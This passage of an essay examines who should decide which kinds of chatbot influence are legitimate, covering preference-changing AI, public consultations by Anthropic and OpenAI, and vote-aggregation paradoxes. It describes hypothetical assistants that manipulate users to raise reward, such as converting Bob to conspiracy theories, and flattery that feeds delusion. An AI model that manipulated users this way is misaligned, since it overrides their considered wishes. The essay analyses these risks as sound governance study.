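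Suppose Alice's assistant learned in training that soothing her worries about health leads to more satisfaction than nagging her to eat vegetables. It soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling happy about it. The later Alice endorses what the assistant did, but the earlier Alice would have been horrified.

Carroll and colleagues make the disagreement precise by giving each state of mind its own reward function, a rule for scoring the AI's actions. Bob, another of their characters, has two states of mind. He now gives −100 to being shown a conspiracy theory, but if the AI shows him one, he becomes a believer and gives +100 to each one after that. An AI that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than zero.

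We may not be able to tell from the scores alone which self to trust because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, changing the story can reverse our intuitions while the mathematics stays the same. We may want to put the original Bob in charge. But the same scores could describe someone who hates exercise until a coach talks him into running, and then loves it. Most people would side with his later self.

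Obeying a person's earlier self can also go badly. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he will hate it once he does. An assistant that served only his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write poems even though he was miserable.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts and found flaws in all of them. If the final self judges, an AI can change a person into someone who approves of its influence. They think the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings has a similar problem, since raters judge a reply after it may already have persuaded or flattered them. Choosing one "correct" self avoids this problem only if somebody knows which self is correct.

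Their most cautious proposal is that an AI may influence someone only if every self the person could become would prefer the result to the AI doing nothing. This protects Bob, because his present self would veto the conspiracy theories. But it would also block the running coach if the man who hates exercise gave running a low enough score. In many situations, the proposal would allow the AI only to do nothing.

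They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help their friends acceptably without a theory of changing selves. That is true, but friends don't usually earn a fee when someone changes their mind. It would be reasonable for companies to give the earlier self more weight when they profit from the change. Under that rule, Alice could still order her burger, but an assistant paid by the restaurant shouldn't talk her into it.

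### Rules that everyone affected could accept

Endorsement depends on whether Ruth approves, so her husband has no say. Public justification includes him, because it requires rules to have reasons that everyone subject to them could accept, whatever their religion or moral philosophy.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that designers should look for principles that people with different moral views can all consider fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. One method he discusses is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which means choosing a rule without knowing who you will be. Someone who might turn out to be Ruth, her husband or a shareholder would probably let the chatbot argue for the riskier fund, since good advice could help all three, but would have little apparent reason to let it leave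 out the fund's worst year.

Gabriel and Geoff Keeling took this further in 2025, in a paper on alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that an AI's conduct must be justifiable to the people it affects, so it isn't enough for the AI to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless. On this view, Ruth's husband has a claim even if he wasn't in the conversation.

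People may have good reasons to reject every proposed rule. Someone who relied on GPT-4o through a depression could reject a rule that removed its warmth. The parents of someone who came to believe a chatbot's delusional claims could reject a rule that kept that warmth. A company might resolve this by declaring one side unreasonable, but then the company would be deciding again.

In T. M. Scanlon's version of the idea, we compare the most serious complaint that any one person could make against each rule, instead of counting how many people are on each side. Losing touch with reality is worse than losing a comforting manner, so keeping GPT-4o exactly as it was looks hard to justify. But a rule that kept the warmth and made the model disagree more might leave everyone with only a moderate complaint. The method doesn't specify how to measure complaints, and reasonable people would measure them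 differently. It still excludes many rules, because higher sales give only the seller a reason to accept a rule.

### Two public consultations

A company can ask people what they would accept instead of imagining it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked Americans in 2023 to help write a constitution for a chatbot. The 1,002 participants matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but only people who had read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family could take part.

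Participants voted on rules such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and after 30 votes they could add rules of their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial examples, seven of them from Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and rules they couldn't implement through training, which left 275 statements. The most widely supported of these became a constitution of 75 principles.

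*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. That is true in part, but the counting method gave minorities some protection. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the share of people who agreed with it in one group multiplied by the share who agreed in the other:

$$\text{score}(s)=P(\text{agree}\mid \text{group A},s)\times P(\text{agree}\mid \text{group B},s)$$

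A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. Suppose everyone in the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agreed with a rule. About 86% of all participants would support it, but it would fail with a score of 0.60. Either group could therefore block a rule. But participants were grouped by how they voted, and people at risk from a particular channel of influence might not vote alike. If 3% of participants had once become dangerously attached to a chatbot, they would have had no veto.

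About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. Both called for friendliness, but Anthropic's was stricter about attachment. Only it included a principle of choosing the reply "least intended to build a relationship with the user", although the public's did call for replies that don't lead people on or deceive them.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested and did about as well as the other at maths and language. They didn't test whether the two models influenced people differently or directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

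In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot. For each request, they ranked four possible replies and explained their ranking. A language model then ranked the same replies using its interpretation of the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

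OpenAI then decided internally what to change. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the results, describes some of the outcomes. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience about any politician or party, as long as the content doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted more political content tailored to individuals, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting voters individually on a large scale.

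OpenAI was probably right to refuse. Participants saw one request at a time, so they had little reason to think about the effect of a campaign sending a million such messages, or about voters like Dolores who would never see them. But the refusal also shows that participants could only advise OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledges that it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules, which contain most of its protections against manipulation. It also never asked participants whether the final wording was what they had meant, and it accepts that a process with so many automated steps may not be legitimate enough.

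Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that AI governance has to be representative, transparent and accountable. Both consultations were fairly transparent, since the companies published the participants' answers. They were only partly representative, because OpenAI's participants all had to read English and Anthropic's all lived in one country. Neither was accountable to its participants, who could do nothing if the company ignored them. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes to fix that by setting up a citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and governments. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents consultations like its own as a way to help keep humanity in control, but the company has so far kept the final say.

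### A vote that contradicts itself

Giving the public real power would still leave the problem of combining people's views. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) analysed the criteria that OpenAI's participants had written or rated. One question was how a chatbot should describe the economic advantages of polygyny (a man having several wives) in rural Senegal. Participants favoured leaving out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, but they also favoured including relevant Islamic context. Different people may have rated the two criteria, but a reply could hardly satisfy both. Hitzig and colleagues made a shorter list without such conflicts, but warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the people they surveyed.

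Majorities can contradict themselves even when every voter is perfectly consistent. Suppose that a channel is manipulative only if it is both covert and harmful, and that three parties vote on whether a chatbot may use it:

| | Is it covert? | Is it harmful? | Is it manipulative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Yes | No | No |
| User | No | Yes | No |
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

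Suppose a panel agrees that a channel is manipulative if it is both covert and harmful. Most members may think the channel is covert, and most may think it is harmful, yet most may deny that it is manipulative, because different members make up each majority. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this problem in courts with several judges, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit named the general version the discursive dilemma. The EU's test for manipulative AI has several elements that must all be present, so a panel of judges applying it could easily face the same problem.

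Asking more people doesn't help. If the four possible combinations of answers are equally common, a group of three will contradict itself in this way about 9% of the time, and a crowd of thousands will do so about 25% of the time.

A cleverer way of counting does not settle the matter either. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss their 2002 theorem that no procedure can always produce consistent group judgements if it accepts any consistent set of individual views, counts everyone equally and treats every question in the same way. A group has to give up one of these conditions, or leave some questions unanswered.

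The usual choice is to stop treating the questions alike. The group can vote on whether the channel is covert and whether it is harmful, then apply the definition to the results, which here makes the channel manipulative. Or it can vote only on whether the channel is manipulative, in which case the group concludes that it is not.

The choice between these methods affects which mistakes a group makes. Suppose each of the three parties is right about each question 70% of the time, independently of the others. This is how often the group would call the channel manipulative:

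| What the channel is really like | Voting on the two questions | Voting only on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Covert and harmful | 61% | 49% |
| Only one of the two | 17% | 11% |
| Neither | 5% | 2% |

Voting on the two questions catches more manipulation but also rejects more legitimate channels. It is probably the better choice where harm would be serious, such as for children. But it also gives the designer a reason to lie. If the designer had said that the channel was open, the majority would have agreed, and the channel would have been judged legitimate.

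A group can instead stop giving everyone's judgment equal weight and let whoever knows most about each question answer it. The channel then counts as manipulative if the designer decides whether it is covert and the user decides whether it is harmful, but not if they swap questions.

Discussion can also help. Majority votes will be consistent if it leads people to line up along a single scale, such as from most to least suspicious of AI companies, with everyone who says yes to a given question at one end. That could happen in a citizens' assembly, but nobody can guarantee it.

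Finally, the group can demand near-unanimity and accept that some questions will get no answer. In the example, the three parties agree on nothing, so there is no verdict. The chatbot will use the channel in the meantime unless a rule forbids it, so the group needs a default for questions on which it reaches no verdict.

### Burdens of proof, vetoes and separate deciders

Steingrüber and Baum doubt that either experts or a purely democratic process can do this job alone. They particularly worry that a group could use AI to impose its values on people who reject them. They suggest combining expert judgement with public participation and adding safeguards against any one body monopolising AI.

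A burden of proof determines the outcome when the evidence is missing or the deciders are split. Chockler and Halpern's regulator puts the burden on the bank, which must show that it needs a variable before using it. The EU's AI Act mostly puts the burden on the regulator, although the company holds the data. If Ruth's company had the burden, it would have to show that mentioning customers' private worries doesn't lead them into choices they regret. It could test this by turning off these remarks for a random half of its customers and, a year later, asking both halves about their decisions.

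The burden of proof should depend on the channel. A company that wants to use a channel people can't notice, or one that works by exploiting a weakness, should have to prove that it does no harm. Open arguments should be allowed unless whoever wants to stop them can prove that they do harm. Requiring proof of safety for every kind of influence would be a mistake, because few small companies could afford a trial before letting a chatbot tell a joke, and a government could suppress arguments it disliked by calling the evidence for their safety inadequate.

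Vetoes protect people whom a majority might ignore. But if everybody had one, as every possible self does in the proposal by Carroll and colleagues, chatbots could hardly do anything. So only people who would bear serious harm should have a veto, and it should apply to the channel, not the message. Dolores shouldn't be able to stop a campaign from arguing for a basic income, but she could reasonably object if it used her neighbours' private fears to do it.

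The counting method from Anthropic's consultation could make such vetoes practical. Organisers could group people by what they stand to lose instead of by how they vote. A rule about emotional warmth would then need support from people who have had a psychotic episode, their families, and people who rely on a chatbot for company. If these groups block each other, the company should have to look for a narrower rule, such as different settings for people at higher risk, and explain its choice publicly.

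Different channels could also have different deciders. This is one possible division:

| Channel | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open argument with claims that people can check | The user | Can evaluate it, ask for sources or leave |
| Shame or pressure that the user requested | The user, who can stop it at any time | Knows what it is for |
| Warmth that builds attachment over months | The user, after some time away, with a veto for groups at serious risk | Attachment can affect the user's judgement |
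| Past confidences used for selling | A regulator, with the burden of proof on the company | Users can't see how the company uses them |
| Hidden political persuasion | A legislature | Affects voters who aren't in the conversation |

A company would have good reason to argue about which row a channel belongs in. Ruth's company, for example, might call the remark about her father part of an open argument, since she could read every word of it. Whoever assigns channels to deciders therefore has a lot of power, and in that sense still has the last word.

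A legislature should probably have the last word, because voters can replace its members and its debates are public. A citizens' assembly could advise it, and would be less exposed to lobbying. The people affected should also be able to challenge the assignments, as Zanna and colleagues propose for causal claims about fairness. The assignments should expire after a few years, because they can quickly become outdated. For example, neither constitution in Anthropic's 2023 exercise contained a rule about advertising, and within three years OpenAI was selling ads in ChatGPT.
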